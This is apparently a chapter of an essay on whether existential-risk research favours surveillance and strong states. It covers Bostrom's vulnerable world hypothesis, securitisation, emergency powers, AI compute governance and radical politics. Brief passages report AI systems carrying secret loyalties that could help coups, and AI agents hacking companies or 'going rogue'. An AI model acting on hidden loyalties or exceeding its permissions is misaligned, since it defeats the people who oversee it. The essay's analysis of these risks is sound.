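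## Does the field favour strong states and surveillance?

A treaty that countries can refuse to join, or leave when they feel threatened, is weak protection against anything that could kill everyone. Some existential risk researchers have therefore asked what it would take to make every government, and even every person, comply. Critics think their answers lead towards a world police state and give today's rulers an excuse to take more power.

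### The urn of inventions

Most versions of this charge start from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. He thinks that we have avoided a black ball so far only through luck, and that we could not put one back.

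He asks readers to imagine that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to cause a nuclear explosion, using a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but clever students would have rediscovered the method. Eventually somebody would have used it to destroy a city, and hundreds of others would have done the same. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew that before physicists did the research.

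According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something illegal, even when more than 99% of people strongly disapprove of it.
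- Nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives. Most are fairly selfish, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis is therefore about global catastrophes, and not only about extinction. He describes four ways it could come true:

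| Type | What goes wrong | His example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals | "Easy nukes" | Policing in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain by causing it | "Safe first strike" | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people gain by doing a little damage each | "Worse global warming" | Global governance |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution |

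In the "safe first strike" example, nuclear submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whoever struck first in the Cold War could then have expected to survive, and each side would have been afraid to wait. In the "worse global warming" example, emissions that might warm the real world by 3°C warm it by 15°C or 20°C.

### Why he arrives at surveillance

Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing people much more effectively, and governing the world much more effectively. He wants people to give up some especially dangerous research, such as research into cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers. But he thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic, and by his definition permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

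He also expects little from making people kinder. Halving the number of would-be destroyers, he estimates, would reduce the risk from easy weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the weapon will be. Suppose 10,000 people would use it. The number of attacks needed to ruin civilisation lies somewhere between 1 and 10,000, with each power of ten equally likely. These are the chances of survival if something stops a given share of the attackers:

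| Attackers stopped | Attackers left | Chance that civilisation survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 25% |
| 99% | 100 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 75% |

By the same arithmetic, an ordinary police force that caught half of the attackers would barely help, so Bostrom looks for a system that catches almost all of them.

Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones that record constantly. AI analyses the recordings and alerts a "freedom officer" to anything suspicious, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. If the tags cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how governments could use such a system.

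Every country would have to take part, since a single attacker with the right virus could kill billions. Bostrom compares a country that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. He adds that the hypothesis is consistent with one dominant superpower imposing the system on everyone else.

False accusations would be a serious problem. If the system stopped 99% of those 10,000 attackers and accused one innocent person in 1,000, it would accuse about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 800 for each real attacker. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably accept locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require the system to accuse no more than about one innocent person in 8,000.

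### Is it a recommendation?

Cremer and Kemp call extreme policing and surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", and Hobson and Corry write that he advocates exceptional measures. Both claims go further than his paper does. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that the possibility that it is true is one reason for more surveillance and global governance, but he says other reasons might outweigh it and explicitly gives no overall verdict.

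The measures he recommends without such conditions are much milder. He wants background checks for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur genetic engineers, better protection for whistle-blowers and a stronger treaty against biological weapons. He would also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people would own the machines.

He admits that his larger remedies could be terrible. Despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to persecute people with unusual lives or opinions. People who knew that somebody was always listening might become timid and conventional. If a bad ideology captured a world government, no other country would be left to show that people could live differently.

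Bostrom's defenders are right that the argument is conditional, but the paper is less neutral than that suggests. Bostrom says almost nothing about how likely these harms are, because people already know about them, so the discussion leans one way. He also argues that waiting for proof may be fatal, because governments would need years to build a surveillance system and a dangerous discovery might give them only days. They might therefore have to build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent groups to agree before anyone could use it. The paper's summary of policy implications includes the claim that general protection requires worldwide surveillance, but none of the drawbacks.

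### Securing humanity

Securitisation theory describes how a problem can leave normal politics, where people argue, vote and compromise. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, members of the Copenhagen School of security studies, set it out in a 1998 book. In their account, somebody with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, usually the nation. If enough people accept this, leaders can do things that would otherwise be unacceptable, such as governing by decree or detaining people without trial. The threat may be real, but the theorists study what happens to politics when leaders describe it this way.

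In *Existential Security* (2020), the political scientist Nathan Sears started from the fact that no threat to survival could be greater than extinction, and proposed a new framework for security policy that would protect humankind. National security protects the state, and "human security", a rival idea from the 1990s, protects individual people. Sears thought neither was adequate, and that treating extinction threats as matters of national security could even make them worse, as happens in arms races.

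Hobson and Corry welcome his attempt to define security, which others in the field had mostly taken for granted. But they doubt that anyone can detach the idea from the state so easily. Modern national security took shape around 1940, above all in the United States, and it brought institutions and a habit of dividing the world into "us" and "them". If leaders decide that humanity needs securing, the same institutions may well take on the task, run by a "global security elite" from the countries that are already most powerful.

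They also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and close, like an army at the border, so the emergency can end when the army leaves. A risk is only the possibility of future harm, which never quite disappears, so measures against it may never end.

Hobson and Corry are warning about what could happen, and they give no case in which concern about extinction has enlarged a security agency. Talk of survival often changes little. The British Parliament declared a climate emergency in May 2019, but ministers gained no special powers. After Rishi Sunak's government acknowledged an existential risk from AI in 2023, it set up the AI Safety Institute to test AI models, but gave it no power to block their release. However, Keir Starmer's government made a small change in the direction Hobson and Corry fear in February 2025, when it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and told it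 to concentrate on crime and national security.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, continues Sears's project without calling for a world state. On nuclear weapons, he suggests that the great powers could restore their relations through "common security". The phrase comes from the Cold War, when a commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme argued that nuclear rivals could be safe only together. His approach would avoid Bostrom's single point of failure, but it depends on rivals trusting each other enough to begin.

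### The Stomp Reflex

Cremer and Kemp believe that governments commonly respond to danger by tightening their own control, a tendency they call the "Stomp Reflex". Governments are supposed to use emergency powers to protect the normal order, then give them up once they have dealt with the danger. But fear makes these powers easy to keep, and the greater the fear, the greater the powers a government can justify. Cremer and Kemp add that ordinary people rarely panic in disasters, but those in charge often do, partly because they expect everyone else to.

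Cremer and Kemp's first modern example is the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. It allowed the government to detain some foreigners indefinitely without a criminal trial. They also link it to PRISM, the programme for collecting internet communications that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. This is not quite right, because PRISM rests mainly on a different law, passed in 2008. The Patriot Act was the basis for another programme Snowden exposed, which collected the phone records of millions of Americans.

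The US phone records programme is a better example for the critics. It ran in secret for years, yet an official oversight board reported in 2014 that it could not find a single case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, so a democracy can take powers back, although doing so took 14 years and a leak. The same board judged the programme that includes PRISM to be valuable, so it is hard to say that mass surveillance never works.

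Cremer and Kemp's next example is the American president's power to launch nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. They quote Richard Nixon's boast that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead within 25 minutes. The scholar Elaine Scarry calls this arrangement "thermonuclear monarchy". It began partly for a democratic reason, since Harry Truman wanted to keep the decision away from the generals. In practice the president did not always hold the power alone, and Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who said that presidents delegated launch authority several ranks down for much of the Cold War. But the arrangement has outlasted the Cold War, and bills to require Congress's consent for a first strike have failed, so it is good evidence that an exceptional power can become normal.

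### Do emergency powers cost lives?

Cremer and Kemp report statistical evidence that the more emergency provisions a government used in a natural disaster, the more people died. They cite a 2018 working paper by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, who later published it as *Emergencies*.

Bjørnskov and Voigt compared up to 122 countries that suffered natural disasters between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution by the powers it offers in an emergency, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property and censoring the press. They accounted for the number of people each disaster affected and the country's income, population and form of government. More people died where constitutions offered more powers, and the power to suspend rights seemed to matter most. The economists favour the explanation that governments use disasters as a pretext to strengthen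 themselves.

However, they measured the powers that constitutions make available, not the powers that governments used. They found no clear difference when a government had declared an emergency, although one would expect more deaths in those cases if emergency powers themselves were killing people. Cremer and Kemp's summary is therefore wrong on an important point.

Constitutions also change rarely, so the study mostly compares countries with each other. A country that gives its leaders sweeping powers may also have corrupt building inspectors or poor hospitals, and statistical controls can remove only some of these differences. Nor did the study observe governments' motives. It casts doubt on the assumption that stronger emergency powers save lives, but it is much weaker evidence that they increase deaths. *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* (Bjørnskov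 and Voigt, 2024) reports the same result, but it is not independent confirmation.

Their related work examines how often governments abuse these powers. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, about one in seven, and found that autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their constitutions. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found the reverse during the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, including those with a better rule of law. This may be because autocrats seldom need to break the law to get what they want.

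A government that breaks the law in a panic also does not always keep its emergency powers afterwards. Most democracies dropped their special measures as the pandemic eased, but Hungary's government, which had gained the power to rule by decree in 2020, declared a new emergency in 2022 because of the war in Ukraine. The Stomp Reflex is therefore a real danger, but it is less automatic than the word "reflex" suggests.

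The idea can even support part of Bostrom's case. He suggests that a surveillance system designed carefully in calm times might prevent frightened politicians from building a worse one after an attack. The Patriot Act shows how badly legislators can write surveillance laws in a few weeks. But if a system were already on standby, the next leader who wanted to abuse it could do so without waiting for a real emergency.

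### Tyranny as an existential risk

Defenders of the field point out that it has always counted permanent tyranny among the disasters it tries to prevent. In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published a collection, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with a chapter on totalitarianism by the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes have tended to soften when a leader died or when people could see that foreigners lived better. Under a world government there would be no foreigners to compare with, and technology might remove the problem of succession. He guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

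*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, explains how a few people might use AI to seize a country. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI systems replaced these people and obeyed only the head of state or the head of a company, nobody would be left to refuse. Developers could also build secret loyalties into systems they sold to the army. The paper recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most powerful ones.

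These proposals would limit presidents and chief executives, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people in the field simply want order. They also answer Cremer and Kemp's objection that the powerful states and technology companies that create most of the danger would also run the surveillance.

But counting tyranny as an existential risk protects liberty less than it appears to. If permanent tyranny is about as bad as extinction, a surveillance system that lowered the chance of extinction from 3% to 1% but added a 2% chance of permanent tyranny would bring no net benefit. That is a useful check on Bostrom's argument, but the calculation gives almost no weight to a police state that lasts only 50 years, and most people want protection from that as well.

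### Enforcement without watching everyone

Some dangers do seem to require enforcement. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had made horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, partly from DNA ordered by post. The project cost about $100,000. Many companies that sell DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, but these checks are voluntary, and somebody who wanted to cause a plague would look for a company that didn't check. Only a rule that binds every supplier could close that gap.

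Such a rule would require inspectors in a few hundred companies rather than making 8 billion people wear cameras. Ordinary police work can also do more than Bostrom's examples suggest. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed eight people with nerve gas in the town of Matsumoto in June 1994. Later that year, police found chemical traces of the gas near the cult's buildings, but they still had not raided the buildings when the cult attacked the Tokyo underground the following March. The police needed to act on the evidence they already had. Bostrom could answer that some future weapon might leave no such traces, and he may be right. That would be a reason to prepare for such a weapon, but not to watch everybody now.

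Advanced AI is easier to police than glass and batteries, because training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. A few companies make these chips, and the data centres that house them use as much electricity as a town. The most drastic proposal for policing AI through its hardware is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so they want an international ban on developing it.

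Under their plan, an international authority would monitor all large collections of advanced chips. They suggest making it illegal to own more than the equivalent of about eight of the best 2024 chips without monitoring. Governments would also ban research into more efficient AI, since better methods would let people do more with fewer chips. If a country built a forbidden data centre and ignored warnings, they say other countries should be ready to destroy the data centre, even if the country that built it had nuclear weapons. Bostrom took a similar position in 2002. Cremer and Kemp note that he thought a country's decision to build nanobots that could destroy the biosphere would justify violating its sovereignty.

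The plan certainly favours strong states. It would restrict scientific publishing and could start a war. But it leaves most people's private lives alone and is aimed largely at some of the world's richest companies, which doesn't fit the image of a field that protects the existing order. Its fairness depends on whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger. Their measures look moderate if superintelligence is nearly certain to kill everyone, but if the chance is 1%, the risk of war might be worse than the risk from superintelligence. The plan could also become more intrusive, because the authority would have to monitor smaller and smaller collections of chips as AI methods improved.

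Most laws have been far milder. California's SB 53, which the AI safety group Encode supported, became law in September 2025. It makes large AI developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistle-blowers, but it does not let the state stop a model's release.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 requires even less from the state. Donald Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally binding and sets no penalty for companies that break it.

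An accord like this worries people who think companies will always cut corners when their rivals do, as in the payoff table for two AI companies. It is also the opposite of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky want. Yet months earlier the same government had tried to punish Anthropic for refusing some military uses of its models. Days after the signing, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). A state can regulate companies weakly and still bring AI under its security officials. This combination fits Hobson and Corry's warning better than a world government does, though Trump could have arrived at it without existential risk researchers.

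### Critics who want more government, and critics who want none

The field's critics disagree on how strong the state should be. Cremer and Kemp complain that researchers dismiss bans and moratoriums too quickly, but bans also require inspectors and penalties for violators. They would subject these powers to democratic control, partly because voters are unlikely to accept measures that sacrifice their lives for a distant utopia. Kemp's other reforms, including a worldwide cap on wealth, would need tax authorities that could see nearly everyone's assets. Many Marxists would go further and have the state own the laboratories.

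Anarchists such as Dunlap and Edwards expect an authority with such powers to serve itself, whoever elected it. Caplan, an unlikely ally, thinks a world of many independent countries is the best protection against permanent tyranny. Neither has a good answer to a weapon that one small group could use to kill everyone, because a community that governs itself well can still die of a plague released on another continent.

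Torres, later one of the field's fiercest opponents, argued in a 2018 book chapter that dangerous technologies were spreading to so many people that states would lose the ability to keep order, even with mass surveillance. The only plausible solution Torres saw was a world government run by a friendly superintelligence. By 2021, Torres was warning that longtermism could be used to justify almost anything.

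The treaty against chemical weapons suggests how much enforcement is possible without a world government. It came into force in 1997, and nearly every country has joined. Inspectors watched members destroy all their declared stockpiles, the last of them in the United States in July 2023. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013, gave up most of its chemical weapons, and used sarin again in 2017.

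## Why does the field seldom turn to radical politics, and is that changing?

The chemical weapons treaty is the kind of success most existential risk researchers hope for. Scientists explained the danger, diplomats negotiated and inspectors checked the results, and none of this required overthrowing a government. The field's members mostly work in a similar way, by publishing research, briefing officials and persuading rich people to fund more of it. They seldom organise strikes or campaign for a different economic system, and critics on the left think this keeps them from dealing with the causes of the danger.

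### Why experts and officials?

Much of this preference comes from how effective altruists compare causes. They estimate the good an extra dollar would do by multiplying three things:

- Importance: how much good it would do to solve 1% of the problem.
- Tractability: what percentage of the problem people would solve by increasing the resources for it by 1%.
- Neglectedness: the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources.

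Suppose unions, parties and charities spend $10 billion a year trying to change the economic system, while a few laboratories spend $10 million a year on better masks for the next pandemic. An extra $1 million increases the first budget by 0.01% and the second by 10%. Changing the economic system would have to be 1,000 times as promising on the other two measures combined for the extra money to do as much good.

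How neglected the cause looks depends heavily on how someone defines it. Very few people who want to change capitalism are trying to prevent extinction. If they spend only $1 million a year on that narrower aim, an extra $1 million doubles the budget, and the cause looks more neglected than masks.

That leaves tractability, and many effective altruists doubt that anyone can stop a profitable technology, let alone replace the economy that produces it. Cremer and Kemp find this pessimism ironic because longtermists fear "lock-in", a state that people can no longer change. If nobody can stop dangerous technologies, humanity is already locked in.

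Many in the field also fear turning extinction into a party issue, and they see climate change as a warning. In a Pew survey in early 2020, 78% of American Democrats but only 21% of Republicans said climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress. AI safety still has supporters in both parties. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, and a campaign against capitalism would have lost most of the Republican votes.

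The field's best-known attempt at electoral politics went badly. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had co-written the advice on chip exports, ran for Congress in Oregon as a Democrat. A group funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him. Local voters resented the outside money, and he lost the primary by a wide margin.

People in the field worry far more about revolution in a nuclear-armed country than about elections, but radical politics need not be violent. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. This is evidence against armed revolt, but also against the idea that mass movements hardly ever win. However, few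 of those campaigns set out to replace an economic system, so their success rate is weak evidence about the chances of ending capitalism.

### Andrew Leigh's case for moderation

Andrew Leigh, the Australian minister who lectured on the economics of extinction, defends moderate politics in his book *What's the Worst That Could Happen? Existential Risk and Extreme Politics* (2021). *Serious risks*, a review in Australian Book Review, blames complacency for the neglect of existential risks, since most politicians spend little time wondering whether humanity will survive the century. Leigh thinks populism makes the neglect worse.

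Leigh uses "populism" to mean politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. Populists tend to distrust experts, attack institutions and dislike international agreements, and they win support by concentrating on immediate grievances. But preventing a catastrophe requires scientists who can spot a danger, institutions that outlast a government, and countries that work together. He points to the pandemic, when Jair Bolsonaro, then Brazil's president, compared covid to "a little flu" and Donald Trump began to withdraw the United States from the World Health Organization. Leigh also fears that populists will dismantle democracy.

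The argument is weaker against radicals who are not populists in this sense. Post-growth economists want enormous changes, but they trust climate scientists more than most moderate politicians do. Moderates have also created much of the danger. The American nuclear stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in 1967, under a mainstream president and with bipartisan support.

Kemp's "Agents of Doom" are a harder case because he does blame a small elite. Leigh's objection is a reason to be careful with such accusations, but it doesn't prove them false. Fossil-fuel companies, for example, did mislead the public about climate change.

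### The institutional critique

The left's main complaint about effective altruism, which philosophers call the "institutional critique", is that effective altruists favour improvements they can measure, such as lives saved by mosquito nets, and neglect the institutions that make people poor.

The Oxford philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed a book by William MacAskill for the London Review of Books in 2015. Her review, *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, calls effective altruism "a conservative movement" because it takes the world's institutions as they are. She complains that MacAskill does not address debt, imperialism, war or the exploitation of labour, and that the movement "doesn't try to understand how power works, except to better align itself with it".

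One of Srinivasan's examples shows how the method can favour familiar careers. MacAskill helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. About one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become members of Parliament. He combined this rate with an estimate of the money a member can influence, and valued the student's attempt at £8 million, enough to justify it. Srinivasan asks what figure he would have given an anti-capitalist revolutionary. He would have needed to estimate the probability and the value of "an unrecognisably different world", and nobody has the records to estimate either.

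She also notices that these calculations assume everyone else will carry on as usual. To take an invented example, suppose 1,000 people can each save one life a year by donating, or can join a campaign that will save 5,000 lives a year if at least 800 of them take part. Anyone who expects only 100 others to join will conclude that donating saves one life and campaigning saves none. If they all reason this way, they will save 1,000 lives instead of 5,000.

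Others have put the complaint more harshly. Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022) calls socialism "the most effective altruism" in its subtitle. The philosopher Alice Crary has recently applied her criticism to AI money. Her *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026) warns that philanthropy can launder a company's reputation, and that even honest effective altruists rely on the assumptions of standard economics.

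### Do effective altruists' principles allow radical change?

In the best-known reply, *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, the philosopher Brian Berkey (2017) argues that nothing in the movement's principles favours charity over politics. Effective altruists want to do the most good they can, so by their own principles they should campaign against an institution if that would do more good than donating. Critics who want them to campaign need to show that it would.

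In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Berkey defended helping people within an unjust system, and the interviewer illustrated his view with the example of a battlefield doctor, who should still treat a wounded soldier and not just protest against the war. The comparison works well for distributing mosquito nets but much less well for existential risk, because extinction leaves no wounded to treat. Everyone in the field is already trying to prevent the catastrophe, so they cannot cite the need to help its victims as a reason to leave its causes to somebody else.

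Srinivasan had conceded the point about principles before Berkey made it. She wrote that effective altruism might support anti-capitalist revolution, and that someone could earn money to fund radicals, as Friedrich Engels did for Karl Marx. She objects to what effective altruists do, so a defence of their principles cannot answer her objection.

Their record is a better answer, though only a partial one. Srinivasan herself mentions their work on immigration and factory farming. Open Philanthropy paid for years of campaigning to put fewer Americans in prison, and gave $50 million to the organisation that took over this work in 2021. These are attempts to change institutions, and some challenge powerful industries, but none would change who owns the economy.

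The criticism about measurement also fits poverty work much better than existential risk. Nobody can measure whether a research grant has helped prevent extinction, yet the field's donors have given hundreds of millions of dollars to work whose success they can only guess at. So they can't reject radical politics just because its results are hard to measure. They need to argue that it would probably fail or do harm, and they have published far less about that than about AI.

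Effective altruists took Srinivasan's review fairly well. *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, a post on their forum, called it some of the most thoughtful criticism they had received from an outsider and said that Srinivasan had talked to MacAskill at length before publishing it. The post also described the review as frustrating, because her view of the world was so different from theirs.

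### Letting the public decide

Cremer and Kemp propose a different kind of politics, in which researchers put risky recommendations before assemblies of ordinary people and then wait for a wider public to approve them. They also want the field to recruit people with different beliefs and backgrounds, reduce hierarchy and avoid conflicts of interest. They complain that analytic moral philosophers dominate the field's highest levels, although the subject needs almost every discipline.

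Their case is partly moral, since they think the people who will bear a risk should help decide whether to take it. They also see democracy as a safeguard, because they find it "vanishingly unlikely" that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people to slightly improve the chance of an intergalactic utopia.

Cremer and Kemp point out that democracies seldom suffer famines, although they do suffer malnutrition, and that democracy makes war less likely. Some of this evidence comes from inside the field. Allan Dafoe, whose theory of military competition they criticise, co-wrote two of the studies they cite, one of which found that giving women the vote made war less likely.

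They are too optimistic about nuclear weapons. They cite polls in which few people support using nuclear weapons, but the answers depend on the question. In 2017 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear attack would kill 2 million Iranian civilians but spare 20,000 American soldiers. About 60% approved of the attack. The Iranian civilians would have had no vote, so an American majority would not have protected them.

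Citizens' assemblies might do better than polls, because their members hear evidence and argue about it for weeks. In Ireland, 99 citizens chosen to resemble the population studied abortion and recommended making it legal, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. But an assembly with no power of its own depends on politicians, who may not like its advice. In France, 150 citizens drawn by lot produced 149 proposals on the climate. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three at once and his government weakened many others.

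Some existential risks are also hard to put before an assembly. Its members cannot discuss the details of a biological weapon without spreading dangerous knowledge, and a government facing a fast-moving emergency may not have months to wait for them. Neither difficulty applies to slower choices, such as whether a country should allow companies to build superintelligence.

### Do diverse groups beat experts?

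Cremer and Kemp also make the bolder claim that democracy finds better answers. They rely on a theorem Lu Hong and Scott Page proved in 2004 about when a varied group of problem-solvers will do better than a group of the most able.

The basic idea is simple enough to show with a toy example. Four plans have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, where 4 is best. Each person starts with one of the plans and improves it until they get stuck. The expert can turn plan 1 into plan 3 and plan 2 into plan 4, but has no idea how to improve plan 3. Each of the three novices knows only one small trick:

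| Starting plan | Expert ends with | Novice A | Novice B | Novice C | The three novices together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

The expert is better than any novice. But 100 copies of the expert would all get stuck at plan 3, whereas the novices can pass a plan around until they reach the best one.

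Hong and Page generalised this. They assumed that no one always finds the best solution, that for every inferior solution there is some kind of person who can improve it, and that one kind of person is best on average. Under these assumptions, a large enough group drawn at random from a vast pool of people will almost certainly do better than an equally large group of the pool's best individuals. The best people in a vast pool will all be alike, so they will get stuck on the same inferior solutions.

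They also ran a simulation in which solvers searched for high numbers among 2,000 random ones arranged in a circle. Ten randomly chosen solvers averaged about 94.5 out of 100, while the ten best averaged about 92.6.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore used this result in her book *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that the safest course is to include everyone, because nobody knows in advance which ways of thinking a future problem will require. In her view, citizens should deliberate first and then settle any remaining disagreements by majority vote. She concludes that the many will usually decide better than even a wise few.

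In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it, because it needed a further assumption about solutions with equal scores. That is easy to repair, but her more serious objection was that the repaired theorem is nearly trivial. Hong and Page had assumed that for every inferior solution there is somebody who can improve it. A large enough random group will therefore always reach the best solution, so it will beat copies of a person who sometimes gets stuck. Defenders rightly answer that a simple theorem can still make a useful point, but most of the conclusion comes from the assumptions.

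The simulation's result also depends on its setting. In 2019 the philosopher Patrick Grim and colleagues repeated it with less random numbers, so that good solutions tended to lie near each other. The best solvers then often beat the random group. This matters because expertise is valuable mainly when problems have a pattern people can learn.

The larger difficulty with applying Hong and Page's theorem to existential risk is that their solvers all agree on what counts as an improvement and recognise one immediately. People disagree about what a good future would be, and nobody can test a plan for surviving an event that has never happened. Cremer and Kemp write that gains in accuracy from diversity "trump" those from individual skill, which is much more than the theorem shows. The theorem gives some support to hiring a wider range of researchers, who might notice a danger that philosophers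 miss. The moral argument about who bears the risk is a much better argument for citizens' assemblies.

### Protesters and the left

Since 2023 some people who fear extinction have protested publicly. PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded that year, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can make them safe and the public has some control over them. In June 2025 its supporters demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Members of a more confrontational group, Stop AI, have blocked OpenAI's doors. In September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

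These are the tactics of a radical movement, but the main demand is to stop building something. Nuclear protesters were similar. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, but most did not want to nationalise the arms industry. The freeze never happened, though some historians think the movement pushed Ronald Reagan towards arms control.

The demand to stop has gained broad support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and there is "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from both the left and the right. Signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who had advised Barack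 Obama. By making public support a condition, one of the field's best-known organisations is now asking for something close to what Cremer and Kemp asked for four years earlier.

Left-wing politicians have approached AI mainly through jobs and electricity. In an October 2025 report, Senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. He proposed shortening the working week, taxing robots, and giving workers shares in large companies and seats on their boards. In December he called for a moratorium on new data centres. He has also spoken about the danger that humans could lose control of AI, which is close to the field's central fear.

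His party is divided. *AI's economic reckoning*, a political briefing, reports that a senior Democrat on the House energy committee also called for a freeze on data centres, while Josh Gottheimer, a moderate from New Jersey, wanted to keep building so that the United States would stay ahead of China. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that Democrats "absolutely cannot let the AI money silence us".

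State politicians have gone further with legislation. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly, the lead sponsors of three state laws call the year's incidents, in which AI agents hacked real companies, "a warning shot". They also write about AI systems "going rogue", a phrase that would have sounded eccentric from a legislator a few years earlier.

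Writers on the radical left often dismiss talk of extinction as advertising for AI companies, but some now take it seriously. In *The Gamble*, an essay for the British anti-capitalist group Plan C, Krist WM uses Marx to explain why the heads of AI companies build something they say could kill everyone. A baker buys a machine that doubles the number of loaves his worker makes in a day. Bread still sells at the old price, so he keeps the saving as extra profit. His rivals then have to buy the machine or go bankrupt, the price falls, and he needs another machine. On this account, AI companies are in the baker's position, and any one owner's good intentions make little difference.

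The essay reaches much the same conclusion about competition as many AI safety researchers do, but proposes a very different remedy. Krist WM writes that "real security will not come from markets or from states" and puts hope in mutual aid, such as the solar power networks that Puerto Ricans ran for themselves after Hurricane Maria. Such networks can save many lives after a disaster, but they cannot stop a company from training a dangerous model.

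People worried about AI safety have joined at least one fight over control of a company. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, together with Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to free its business from its non-profit parent's control. OpenAI backed down in part. Under the arrangement it completed that October, the non-profit appoints the business's board but owns only about a quarter of the business. The campaigners were defending an unusual form of ownership that already existed, which is easier than establishing a new one.

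### "Pacing the Frontier"

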